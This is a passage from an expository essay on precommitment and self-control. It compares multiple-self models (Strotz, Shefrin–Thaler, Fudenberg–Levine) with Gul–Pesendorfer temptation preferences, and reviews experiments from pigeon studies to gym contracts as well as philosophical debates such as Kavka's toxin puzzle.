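The difficulty arises only if the agent can choose g from a continuous range. If g had to be a multiple of 0.01, she would pick 0.51. The difficulty is therefore mainly a problem for theorists who want to use calculus, and a weak objection to the idea that people play against their future selves.

### A planner and a series of doers

In Strotz's theory, the conflict is between selves at different times. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, thought this left out the experience of being torn at a single moment. They model a person as an organisation with one lasting planner and a separate "doer" for each period. Each doer controls that period's spending and cares only about that period's pleasure. The planner doesn't consume anything but cares about the pleasure of all the doers. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against the person's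 entire future income and spend everything.

Shefrin and Thaler also object that a predictable change of preference isn't enough to make precommitment rational. They imagine a man who always prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. If he shops at three, it isn't obvious that he should buy fish. They contrast him with someone who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good, and who could avoid this by phoning in his order at three. Phoning ahead makes sense only because he regards his afternoon judgement as better. Strotz's equations leave out this kind of judgement, which the planner's preferences include.

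The planner moves first and can influence the doers in two ways. It can impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays each doer a fixed amount. It can also change what a doer enjoys, for instance by making him feel guilty about spending. Guilt makes him stop spending sooner, but it also reduces his enjoyment of what he does spend.

Suppose two doers share 12 units, and the planner wants each to spend 6. Each doer's pleasure is the natural logarithm of his spending. A rule that limits the first doer to 6 leaves him with a pleasure of about 1.79. The planner could instead make him feel guilt equal to one sixth of whatever he spends. He would then choose to spend 6, the same amount as under the rule, but the guilt would reduce his pleasure to about 0.79.

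Rules have drawbacks, which Shefrin and Thaler illustrate with a bank. An owner who handles loan applications herself uses both a credit-scoring formula and a personal interview, because she learns things in the interview that the formula leaves out. If she hires an employee who judges borrowers just as well, she may still abolish the interview and rely on the formula, since the employee doesn't keep the profits and may become careless or dishonest. She gives up useful information to protect herself against the employee. Similarly, a person who follows a strict rule loses the chance to make sensible exceptions. Shefrin and Thaler add this loss of flexibility to Strotz's explanation of why people don't bind themselves more often. An outsider who enforces a rule is often expensive, partly because it is hard to specify all the legitimate exceptions in advance.

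The planner and the doers resemble a team because together they determine what the person spends. A doer under a rule is a committed version of the same doer without the rule, because he wants the same things but has fewer options. Guilt changes what the doer wants, much as a drug might dull Ulysses' taste for music, so it is not a commitment.

### A long-run self who pays for self-control

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) developed a similar idea into a more general and exact theory. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, one for each period. They all agree on how good each period's outcome is, and differ only in that each short-run self ignores everything after its own period.

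In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to exert. Exerting self-control changes the short-run self's preferences and lowers the utility of both selves. The short-run self then acts. The long-run self can't settle her self-control for all periods at the start.

Since the short-run self simply does what is best for itself in the current period, the long-run self can predict how it will respond. She can get it to take any action, if she accepts the loss of utility. Let C(y, a) be the smallest loss that makes the short-run self choose action a in situation y. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the equilibria of the game are equivalent to the solutions of a problem for a single decision-maker, who maximises the expected value of

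Σ δᵗ⁻¹ · [u(y, a) − C(y, a)]

where the sum runs over the periods, and y and a are the situation and the action in period t. The short-run selves no longer appear as players, and only the cost of controlling them remains.

We can apply this to the choice between 6 at time 1 and 10 at time 2. Suppose that the long-run self doesn't discount, and that each unit of immediate pleasure the short-run self gives up reduces her payoff by half a unit. Refusing the 6 then reduces her payoff by 3. Waiting gives her 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than 6, so she waits.

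She would do better still to commit at time 0. The short-run self at time 0 gets nothing from either reward, so it doesn't care whether the early one is available later. The long-run self can therefore get her to commit while giving up almost no utility, and she ends up with the full 10. In the theory, committing is harder once the 6 is within reach, because the short-run self then has something to lose.

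This agent would give up as much as 3 for the commitment even though she would have resisted the temptation anyway. In Strotz's theory, an option that the agent will certainly leave unused does no harm, so a sophisticated agent won't give up anything to remove it. If self-control reduced her payoff by 0.9 per unit instead, waiting would be worth only 4.6, so she would take the 6, and the commitment would be worth 4 to her.

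Fudenberg and Levine apply the same reasoning to saving. If a person keeps her wealth in a bank, and one short-run self withdraws the money that another spends, she can limit her spending with little effort by withdrawing only a small amount. She then saves as much as she would if self-control took no effort. But unexpected cash reaches a short-run self who can spend it at once, so they predict that she will spend all of a windfall if it is small enough.

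In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) later identified a fault in this theory. It gives no value to a commitment made in the same period as the temptation, but it can give a high value to one made a period earlier, however short the period. If periods last minutes, committing a minute ahead would take almost no effort, so the theory would predict that people can easily escape a temptation as long as they act just before it arrives.

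Their solution is to make the short-run selves slightly less short-sighted. Suppose a short-run self weights the next period's utility by one half, the period after that by one quarter, and so on. The short-run self at time 1 values the rewards at 6 and 5, so waiting means giving up 1, and controlling it reduces the long-run self's utility by 0.5. The short-run self at time 0 values them at 3 and 2.5, so committing then reduces her utility by 0.25. Committing a period earlier would reduce it by 0.125. The loss is still smaller for earlier commitments, but it shrinks gradually with distance instead of dropping suddenly to zero.

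Like the planner and the doers, the long-run and short-run selves resemble members of a team, and the long-run self influences the short-run self mainly by changing what it wants. A commitment at time 0 instead removes an option from a later short-run self. However, Fudenberg and Levine say that their theory can equally well describe one self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems. Their equivalence result supports this, since it lets them calculate the person's behaviour without a second player.

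### An Ego that divides the budget

In these theories, the self in charge has its own view of what the person should do. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) instead puts a self in charge that has neither of the conflicting preferences. Its model has three sub-selves, called Hot, Cold and Ego. Hot is impulsive and Cold takes a broader view, but both enjoy an ordinary good and a temptation good, such as chocolate. Hot is willing to give up more of the ordinary good for a bit more chocolate than Cold is. Ego, which is in charge, has no taste for either good and aims only to maximise a weighted average of Hot's and Cold's utility.

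Ego moves first and divides the person's budget between Hot and Cold, who then shop at the same time. Since they share a body, each benefits from everything either one buys.

In one of their examples, Hot wants to spend 70% of the whole budget on the temptation good, and Cold wants to spend 40%. Suppose the budget is 100. If Ego gives Cold only 20, Cold spends it all on the ordinary good. Hot then spends 70 on the temptation good and 10 on the ordinary good, so the person ends up with the mixture Hot wanted. Cold's budget makes no difference because Hot adjusts to whatever Cold buys. If Ego gives Cold 80 instead, the reverse happens, and the person ends up with the mixture Cold wanted.

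Cold's budget affects the outcome only if it is between 30 and 60. Within that range, neither self can get its ideal mixture, so each spends everything on the good it cares about more. Liu and colleagues prove that Ego always chooses a division within the corresponding range. If Ego weights Hot and Cold equally, and the temptation good costs twice as much per unit as the ordinary one, Ego gives Cold about 46 and Hot about 54. Hot then buys only the temptation good and Cold buys only the ordinary one, although either would have bought some of both with the whole budget.

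Liu and colleagues also analyse a version in which Cold shops before Hot, as a Stackelberg leader would. They find that going first gives Cold no advantage over Hot, and that Ego's choice and the person's total consumption stay the same. The order of moves does make a large difference when firms compete over quantities.

The three sub-selves are much more like a team than like a person before and after a commitment. When Ego gives Hot a smaller budget, Hot loses options, but the money goes to Cold, whose purchases are part of Hot's environment. Ego's decision therefore changes both the rows and the columns of Hot's table, while a commitment changes only the rows.

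The model's extra agents are also less necessary than they first appear. Ego can produce any mixture between Hot's and Cold's ideals by moving money between them. A single shopper whose utility was the same weighted average would choose from the same range, and in the example would also spend about 54 on the temptation good and 46 on the ordinary one. An observer who saw only the purchases could not tell whether one agent or three had made them.

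## One agent or several: preferences over menus and what experiments show

Models with several selves explain precommitment as the result of a conflict between agents who want different things. A rival account in economics has only one agent, whose preferences stay the same. She wants fewer options because a tempting option can make her worse off just by being available.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, imagine a woman who decides in the morning that she wants a vegetarian lunch, but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She could go to a vegetarian restaurant. She could also order the vegetarian dish at an ordinary restaurant, but having to resist the hamburger would make her enjoy her lunch less. The theory is about her preferences among menus, which are sets of options she will choose from later.

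The earlier argument that deleting options never helps assumed that an unused option does no harm. Gul and Pesendorfer drop this assumption.

### Set betweenness and the temptation formula

Someone who never feels tempted judges a menu by the best thing on it. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, adding B's options to A makes no difference to her. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with a weaker condition, called set betweenness:

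if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

Here ≽ means "is at least as good as", and A ∪ B is the menu with all the options from both. The combined menu can't be better than the better of the two or worse than the worse one. If the woman would rather commit to the vegetarian dish than to the hamburger, she can rank the menus in three ways:

- The menu with both dishes is as good as the vegetarian dish alone, so the hamburger doesn't tempt her.
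- The menu with both is worse than the vegetarian dish alone but better than the hamburger alone, so she expects to resist at some cost.
- The menu with both is no better than the hamburger alone, so she expects to give in.

Set betweenness follows from assuming that an unchosen option can't make the agent better off and that only the most tempting unchosen option can make her worse off.

Gul and Pesendorfer add three conditions that economists commonly impose. The agent can rank all menus consistently, small changes to a menu don't make its value jump, and her preference between two menus doesn't change if there is some chance that she will get a third menu whichever she picks. They prove that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when she values a menu M by

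U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

The function u measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting option, exercising self-control lowers her utility by the difference in v between the two. The menu's value is therefore the u of the option she chooses, minus any loss from self-control.

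### Giving in and resisting

Suppose she will choose between a large, later reward and a small, immediate one, with u(large) = 5, u(small) = 3 and v(large) = 0. The result depends on v(small), which measures how tempting the small reward is.

| | Strong temptation: v(small) = 4 | Weak temptation: v(small) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u + v of the large reward | 5 | 5 |
| u + v of the small reward | 7 | 4 |
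| Her choice | small | large |
| Value of the menu with both | 7 − 4 = 3 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Value of the menu with only the large reward | 5 | 5 |

When the temptation is strong, she gives in and gets 3, so removing the small reward is worth 2 to her. When the temptation is weak, she takes the large reward, but resisting lowers her payoff by 1. She would therefore give up as much as 1 to remove the small reward, even though she would take the large one either way.

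Strotz's model of successive selves gives the same values when the temptation is strong. The later self cares only about v, so it takes the small reward, which the earlier self values at 3. But the model can't give the value of 4 for the weak temptation, because a later self who finds the small reward even slightly more attractive will take it, and the menu with both rewards is again worth 3.

Sarver (2024), in the lecture slides *Temptation and Self-Control*, uses a lunch with three options to compare the theories.

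| | Salad | Chicken sandwich | Hamburger |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| v | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| u + v | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Strotz's later self eats the hamburger whenever it is available, so the full menu is worth 1. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent compromises on the chicken sandwich. Resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 1, so the full menu is worth 3. If the restaurant ran out of chicken, she would eat the salad, but resisting the hamburger would then lower her utility by 3, and the menu would be worth only 2. She therefore wants the sandwich on the menu if the hamburger is there, but if she could rule out the hamburger, she would want to rule out the sandwich too.

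Sarver also shows that multiplying v by larger and larger numbers, which makes temptation harder to resist, brings Gul and Pesendorfer's values closer to Strotz's. In the lunch example, the two match once v is more than three times its original size.

A Cartesian frame can represent this agent only if the frame's outcomes include the effort of resisting, so that "the large reward after a struggle" and "the large reward without a struggle" are different outcomes. As with Rachel's running contract, the larger agent is then the person who has not yet decided whether to bind herself.

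### How much choices can reveal

Gul and Pesendorfer showed in 2005 that if people behave as Strotz described, an observer cannot tell from their choices whether his theory or the single-agent theory is right. Any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory also fits a single agent who finds self-control very difficult. The single-agent theory also avoids the problem in Peleg and Yaari's example, where the first self has no best choice.

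Someone who values the three menus at 5, 4 and 3, as in the weak temptation example, fits the single-agent theory but not Strotz's. An experiment could therefore favor the single-agent theory over Strotz's, but no finite number of choices could favor Strotz's over the single-agent theory. This makes the single-agent theory harder to refute, but that isn't a reason to believe it.

Strotz's theory can also account for the weak temptation if the earlier self is unsure what the later self will want. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, proved that for every agent who follows Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, some series of selves with a random temptation ranks all menus the same way. They give the later self the utility v + k · u, where k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The higher k is, the more the later self cares about what the earlier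 self wanted.

With the weak temptation, the later self values the large reward at 5k and the small one at 1 + 3k. It takes the large reward if k is above one half, which happens half the time, so the menu is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4 to the earlier self. This matches the formula. With the strong temptation, the later self compares 5k with 4 + 3k and always takes the small reward, so the menu is worth 3, which also matches.

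The general proof uses the highest utility that the later self can reach at each k. As k rises, this utility rises at a rate equal to the u of whatever the later self chooses. Its total rise between k = 0 and k = 1 is therefore the average u of those choices, which is what the earlier self expects to get. The highest utility is the maximum of v when k is 0 and the maximum of u + v when k is 1, so the earlier self expects the maximum of u + v minus the maximum of v, which is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

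The two theories still differ about what she does after choosing a menu. With the weak temptation, the single agent always takes the large reward, whereas the random later self takes the small reward half the time. Dekel and Lipman conclude that researchers need to observe choices from menus as well as choices between them.

Even that wouldn't reveal how many agents there are. Dekel and Lipman mention an earlier result by Benabou and Pycia, who derived the same formula from a game in which a present self and a future self fight a costly battle for control. Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self would also give something up to avoid a temptation she expects to resist. Evidence of costly self-control therefore counts against Strotz's model, at least when its selves know what they will want, but not against models with several selves in general.

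### A bond that the later self approves of

The number of agents matters more for deciding whether a binding commitment is good for the person. In an example from Gul and Pesendorfer's 2005 paper, a consumer can hold her wealth in an asset she can spend at any time or in one that is locked until later. She chooses the locked asset because she would spend the other one early. The numbers from the strong temptation illustrate two ways to interpret her choice.

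| | Strotz's earlier self | Strotz's later self | The single agent, at both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, gets the large reward | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Free, takes the small reward | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Free, takes the large reward | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Under both interpretations, she binds herself if she can and takes the small reward if she is free. If she is a series of successive selves, binding benefits the earlier self but leaves the later self worse off. A single agent is better off bound at both times. She gives in when free because resisting would be even worse, and she would still rather not have had the option. Gul and Pesendorfer call this single-agent interpretation time-consistent.

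They see the clear answers this interpretation gives about welfare as an advantage. For example, to find out whether a tax on early spending would make her better off, we only need to ask whether she would vote for it when it was introduced. But this is a reason to want the interpretation to be true rather than evidence for it, and they acknowledge that the behaviour fits both interpretations.

If she were offered the bond again at the moment of temptation, she might refuse it under either interpretation, because the small reward would still be within reach while she decided and accepting the bond would take self-control. Her complaints once she is bound might be more informative. Taken literally, the formula implies that an option tempts her only if she can choose it, so if the ropes hold, Ulysses should feel no temptation and have no reason to beg. His begging suggests either that he wants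 what he can't have or that he thinks the crew might give in, in which case leaving the mast is still on his menu.

### Temptations that don't fit the formula

Set betweenness rules out some familiar kinds of temptation. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) imagine a dieter who wants to eat only broccoli but may crave either chocolate cake or potato chips, and doesn't know in advance which. If only the cake is available and she craves chips, she can easily eat the broccoli. If both snacks are available, she will give in whichever she craves.

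With the assigned utilities, a menu of only broccoli is worth 3. Adding either snack alone reduces the value to 1.5, because the agent gives in to it half the time, and adding both reduces it to 0. This violates set betweenness, which requires the menu with both snacks to be worth 1.5 because it combines two menus that are each worth 1.5.

Dekel and colleagues therefore keep the single agent but let the temptation vary. They argue that uncertainty about temptation can also explain why people overcommit, by paying for a stronger commitment than they turn out to need, or undercommit, by choosing too weak a penalty.

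Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, consider people who decline to bind themselves and then give in to temptation. Their example is a compulsive gambler who thinks a film would be a better way to spend the evening than heavy gambling. She persuades herself that a little recreational gambling would be fine, goes to the casino and gambles heavily. To represent this, they add a middle period in which she decides whether to bind herself while temptation is already affecting her judgement.

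Suppose that, in the strong temptation example, keeping the small reward available has a temptation value of 4 in the middle period, and the bond has a temptation value of 0. Accepting the bond scores 5 + 0 = 5, and refusing it scores 3 + 4 = 7, so she refuses and later takes the small reward. In an even earlier period, when nothing tempts her, she can foresee this and would like somebody to impose the bond without asking her again. If the temptation value of keeping the small reward available were only 1, refusing would score 3 + 1 = 4, and she would accept the bond.

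This helps explain why few people bind themselves, but it makes the theory harder to test. Someone who refuses a bond might have no problem with temptation, might not foresee the problem, or might already be too tempted to accept.

### Pigeons that bind themselves

Precommitment may not require any of this foresight. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) cites Rachlin and Green's 1972 experiment with pigeons as a demonstration of precommitment in animals. To precommit in this sense, an animal must avoid a situation that offers both a small reward now and a larger one later, and instead enter a situation that offers only the larger reward.

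*Reassessing intertemporal choice* summarises two other experiments in which pigeons that faced the choice took the larger, later reward only 3% of the time on average, even though it provided three times as much food. A pigeon that avoids such a choice is therefore probably giving up the smaller, earlier reward it would have taken.

An animal may precommit out of habit, because it has learned that one course of action leads to more food. Kurth-Nelson and Redish write that nobody knows how far precommitment depends on insight. They had earlier tested four computer models of how animals learn from rewards, and only one produced precommitment. That model consists of many simple learners working in parallel, each discounting the future exponentially at its own rate.

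For example, suppose an animal has two such learners and acts on the average of their valuations. With each step of delay, a reward keeps 90% of its value for one learner and 10% for the other. The animal can take a reward of 6 or wait one more step for a reward of 10.

| | Patient learner | Impatient learner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of choice: 6 now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| At the time of choice: 10 a step later | 9 | 1 | 5 |
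| One step earlier: the 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| One step earlier: the 10 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

At the time of choice, the animal takes the 6. One step earlier, it prefers the 10, so it will avoid the choice if it can. The patient learner always prefers the 10, and the impatient one always prefers the 6. This model contains several agents, but they all exist at once and none is a later stage of the animal.

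A single learner with non-exponential discounting could behave the same way as the pigeons, so the pigeon experiments don't show that this model is right. But they suggest that precommitment alone is weak evidence of a far-sighted planner who knows her own weaknesses.

### Ranking menus in the laboratory

Researchers can test the theories more directly by asking people to rank menus. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who want to remove a temptation they expect to resist. Such people matter for policy because a smoking ban, for example, might help even former smokers who would not have smoked anyway, since they would no longer have to resist.

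The experiment had 120 subjects at New York University. Each wrote down a strange or incredible event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The subjects then had a 45-minute task, which was to watch a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random times, they had to enter the last number they had seen, for $2 per correct answer. The temptation was to read the winning story during the task, but subjects who did so would be paid for only four of the five answers.

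Before the task, the subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, a subject got the free choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, they were more likely to get a menu they had ranked highly. Toussaert could therefore see how subjects behaved when they had a free choice they would have preferred not to have.

Forty-three subjects (36%) ranked no access first, free choice second and certain access last, the pattern for costly self-control. Only three (2.5%) ranked no access first and the other two menus equal, as Strotz's theory implies for someone who expects to give in. The ranking gave subjects no strict reason to report ties, so Toussaert also asked whether they would pay up to 50 cents, or work up to ten extra minutes, to get a menu they had ranked higher. Counting only the preferences that subjects would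 pay or work for, 28 subjects (23%) fitted the self-control pattern and three still fitted Strotz's.

Dekel and Lipman showed that people whose temptation is random can have the same ranking, but such people would sometimes give in. Of the 43 subjects with the self-control pattern, only one guessed that somebody with the same ranking would read the story. Twenty-seven of the 43 got the free choice, and only one of them read the story, compared with 15 of the 60 other subjects who got the free choice.

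The amounts that these subjects would pay are also evidence against random temptation. If they wanted the story removed because they might give in and read it, those who thought this more likely should have been willing to pay more. But those who were sure they wouldn't read it would pay 15 cents on average to remove it, and those who were less sure would pay 13 cents. Curiosity made a larger difference, with subjects who were interested in the story willing to pay 20 cents and the others 7 cents. The formula implies this, since resisting is harder when the option is more tempting. However, these comparisons involve only 43 people and very small sums.

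Toussaert also looked for direct evidence that resisting the story took effort. Of the subjects with no access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who could choose whether to read it. The gap stayed about the same after Toussaert adjusted for more motivated subjects being more likely to get the menu without the story, but it was then only marginally significant.

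The experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of Strotz's theory, in which people know exactly what they will want, at least for a mild temptation like this one. It gives less support to set betweenness. Forty-one subjects ranked the free choice above both other menus, and eight ranked it below both. Both rankings violate set betweenness, so at least 49 subjects did so, more than the 43 who fitted the self-control pattern. Counting only the preferences that people would pay for, at least 30 subjects violated set betweenness and 28 fitted the self-control pattern.

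Most of these violations came from people who wanted to keep their options open. Dean (2022), in the lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control*, describes an experiment with McNeill in which 124 people did addition problems for pay. One contract paid 20 cents for 20 sums, another paid 40 cents for 50, and a flexible one let subjects do either. Here too, more subjects preferred flexibility (35%) than commitment (6%). Of those who preferred the flexible contract to the 50-sum contract, 37% did only 20 sums when they had the choice, compared with 9% of the rest.

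### Contracts to go to the gym more, and less

Field studies usually measure how many people accept a bond, and researchers often treat this as the number who know they have a self-control problem. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who chooses commitment?*, tested this assumption with 1,248 members of a gym in the midwestern United States.

The members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would receive only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional $80 could never earn them more money, so the only apparent reason to choose it was to make themselves go. Forty-nine percent chose it. The share was 64% when the condition was at least 8 visits and 32% when it was at least 16.

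Carrera and colleagues then offered members the reverse choice, between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment. Nearly half of those who signed up to go at least a certain number of times also signed up to go fewer times than that, so the choices probably weren't all made by people who think they exercise too much.

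Neither the single agent nor Strotz's selves can explain this, if the members really preferred each contract to having none. Suppose a member can only go often or go rarely. One contract penalizes going rarely, and the other penalizes going often. A menu that combined the two contracts would include both options without a penalty, so it would be as good as having no contract. By set betweenness, the combined menu is at least as good as the worse of the two contracts, so having no contract can't be worse than both. The same argument applies to Strotz's selves, because his model also satisfies set betweenness.

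Indifference doesn't seem to be the main reason members accepted both contracts. A member might be indifferent if she expected to meet the condition anyway, for instance, but people who expected to go at least two or four times more than the limit were nearly as likely as everyone else to choose a contract for fewer visits. Carrera and colleagues also found no sign that members had mixed up the two kinds of contract. They suggest that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt some pressure to accept what the researchers offered. People who chose one kind of contract were more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if some people are more prone than others to these mistakes or pressures.

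The gym members did want to change their behaviour. Carrera and colleagues measured how much by asking what members would pay for a small reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times and wants only the money should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more, she must also value the extra exercise the reward will get her to do. By this measure, members valued getting themselves to go one more time at $1.78 on average. But those who valued it more were only slightly more likely to sign a contract to go more often.

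Carrera and colleagues showed some gym members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. These members then put a higher value on changing their behaviour, but were less likely to sign contracts to go more often, presumably because they were less confident of earning the $80 the contracts offered. In terms of β–δ discounting, members had an average β of 0.55 but expected it to be 0.84, or 0.78 if they had been given the information.

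The contracts increased exercise, with members who received the 12-visit contract making 3.5 more visits on average. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left the people who chose them worse off, by about $8, $19 and $11 for the 8-, 12- and 16-visit versions. These estimates measure welfare by people's long-run preferences, the standard most favourable to a bond. A simple payment for each visit would have produced the same increase more efficiently.

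### Workers who learned what a bond was worth

The gym members had no chance to learn from using the contracts before they chose. In an experiment by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), which Dean describes, 102 workers at a data-entry firm in Mysore, India, could choose a bond repeatedly over eight months. The firm paid them weekly by the number of data fields they entered, and their output rose as payday approached. People who work harder when the reward is near would be expected to show this pattern, although Dean notes that the rise was more gradual than β–δ discounting seems to imply.

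In some weeks, the workers could set themselves a daily target. They got their normal pay if they reached it and half if they missed it. On days they came to work, they chose a target above zero 36% of the time. The option to set a target raised output by 120 fields a day, or about 2%. The increase was 156 fields when they could choose the evening before and 84 when they chose in the morning, although the morning effect was not statistically significant. The direction of this difference fits the idea that people bind themselves more readily before the temptation arrives.

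The workers whose output rose most before payday were also more likely to choose a target, and having the option raised their output more. But Carrera and colleagues point out that this link between targets and self-control appeared only after the workers had repeated experience with the targets. The workers' first choices may have been as unreliable as those of the gym members.

Other studies have mixed results on whether the people who accept bonds are the ones who need them. Carrera and colleagues list some that found a positive relationship between accepting a bond and making inconsistent choices, others a weak one and others a negative one. People also commit less often when it costs them money or puts their own money at risk. In a 2015 experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, which Toussaert discusses, 59% of subjects chose a commitment when it was free, but almost none did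 when it cost 25 cents. In the studies that Dean tabulates, an average of 22% of people accepted contracts with penalties when they had to risk their own money, compared with 47% when the money came from the researchers.

Together, these studies make it likely that some people want to be bound, including some who would have resisted temptation without the bond. But they don't show that everyone who accepts a free bond wants to be bound. The evidence is most convincing when people pay for the bond or keep choosing it after they have seen what it does.

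## Keeping a plan without being bound

The gym contracts and ropes described so far change what an agent can do or what doing it costs. Some philosophers think a person can often manage without them, because having decided to do something is itself a reason to do it. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, retells the Ulysses story to make this point. Ulysses is walking home from the office past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He wants dinner and a good night's sleep, but he expects to prefer joining his friends once they call him over. So he decides in advance to wave and walk on.

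### Whether a decision can bind

Elster argued in 1979 that this decision can't help. For him, preferring one thing to another means choosing it when both are available. If Ulysses will prefer the bar, then by definition he will go in, whatever he decided earlier. A rational Ulysses therefore has to put the bar out of reach, perhaps by taking another route. Verbeek calls this causal commitment because it changes Ulysses' options rather than his reasons.

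This argument depends mostly on Elster's definition of preference. Verbeek instead treats a preference as a judgement that one thing is better than another, so Ulysses can prefer the bar and still walk past it. This leaves open whether walking past would be rational.

The philosopher Scott Shapiro claimed that a genuine decision removes the other option. In a Cartesian frame, deciding to go home would delete the row for entering the bar. Verbeek objects that this would rule out weakness of will, since anyone who really decided to do the right thing would do it. If Ulysses ended up in the bar, Shapiro would have to say that he had never really decided to go home, while most people would say that he decided and then failed. Verbeek wants to keep the row and explain why Ulysses shouldn't choose it.

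His explanation uses Michael Bratman's theory of planning. People have too little time and information to decide everything at the moment of action, so they settle some questions early. Someone who plans to attend a conference stops considering a faculty meeting on the same day and starts working out how to get there. Plans are useful in this way only if people don't reconsider them until they learn something new. Ulysses already knew the bar would come to look attractive, so when it does, he has learned nothing that justifies reconsidering his plan.

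That still doesn't explain why the earlier preference should win. Verbeek answers that Ulysses has reason to trust the earlier preference more, since he will make the later judgement in a hurry with his friends shouting. He contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that older boys come to like them. Mark also expects his preferences to change, but he has no reason to think his judgement will get worse, so he shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life. Verbeek also accepts that people who expect to be unable to act on their decisions should use constraints such as ropes.

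If deciding to go home gives Ulysses a reason to go, it seems people could create a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. John Broome avoids the problem by saying that the decision creates no reason, and only requires Ulysses either to go home or give up the decision. But then Ulysses can give it up at the door of the bar. Govert den Hartogh compares an earlier decision to a doctor's advice, which is worth following because the doctor is better placed to judge.

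Verbeek largely agrees with den Hartogh about Ulysses, but thinks some decisions create reasons from nothing. His example is a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and to Jane on tails. If the coin lands tails, fairness gives her a strong reason to choose Jane, but only because she assigned tails to Jane.

The example is convincing, but it differs greatly from the bar case. The mother had nothing against choosing Jane, whereas Ulysses' decision has to override something he wants. The comparison with a doctor suits him better, but it works only while he has reason to distrust his later judgement.

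### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case in which the later judgement is sound. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

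This looks easy, but Kavka argues that a rational person will probably fail. We can set out his reasoning in four steps:

1. You get the money only if you intend at midnight to drink the toxin.
2. You can't intend to do something while planning or expecting not to do it.
3. By the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not. Drinking won't affect that, so you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
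4. You are rational and know all this at midnight, so you expect not to drink.

So you can't form the intention. The contract forbids causal commitments that would solve the problem, such as signing away all your assets to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, or hiring someone to kill you if you fail. It also forbids hypnosis and making yourself forget the facts. Kavka concludes that intentions resemble beliefs. A large reward for intending to drink isn't a reason to drink, so it doesn't make you able to form the intention, just as a large reward for believing something doesn't make you able to believe it.

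Philosophers who reject the conclusion mostly attack the third step. Suppose the day of illness is as bad as losing $5,000.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | $995,000 |
| Intend to drink, then change your mind | $1,000,000 |
| Never form the intention | $0 |

Kavka compares the first two rows, as anyone deciding that afternoon whether to drink the toxin would. David Gauthier compares the first with the third. He holds that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than having no plan. On his view, drinking is therefore rational, and because you can foresee this at midnight, you can form the intention and collect the money.

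Edward McClennen reaches a similar result with his theory of resolute choice. Unlike a consistent planner, who plans around what her later self will want, a resolute agent picks the plan that is best at the outset and treats each later choice as part of it rather than deciding afresh. McClennen recommends this partly because it saves the agent the resources needed to bind herself.

Bratman, whose theory Verbeek relies on, would not drink the toxin. He asks whether you would later regret abandoning the plan. If Ulysses went into the bar, he would regret it the next morning, when he had a hangover and an angry wife. Someone who kept the million and poured the toxin away would have nothing to regret. An agent who follows Bratman's theory therefore walks past the bar but doesn't win the million.

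People who accept Gauthier's answer end up richer. But that is only a reason to want to accept it, and Kavka's point was that people can't adopt a belief or an intention because it would benefit them. Someone who finds the second row decisive in the afternoon will not be able to persuade herself otherwise at midnight.

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou suggests that if resolute choice is rational, precommitment would be a needlessly roundabout method, useful only to people who are irrationally irresolute. Andreou also points out that precommitting itself takes some self-control. A procrastinator can put off setting the deadline that was supposed to stop the procrastination.

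### Rules that depend on one's own reputation

Verbeek and McClennen think a person can rationally act against a present preference. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained self-control without assuming this. In his account, each stage of a person does what it most wants but treats its choice as a precedent for later ones.

The agent in the earlier example gives future rewards half weight, so waiting a step for 10 is worth 5 to her, which is 1 less than taking 6 now. Suppose she will face the same choice again, and giving in today would raise the chance that she gives in next time by p. Both of the later rewards are in the future, so today she values them at 5 and 3, a difference of 2. She should wait today if 2p is more than 1. If giving in today would raise the chance of giving in by p at each of five later choices, she should wait if p is more than one tenth.

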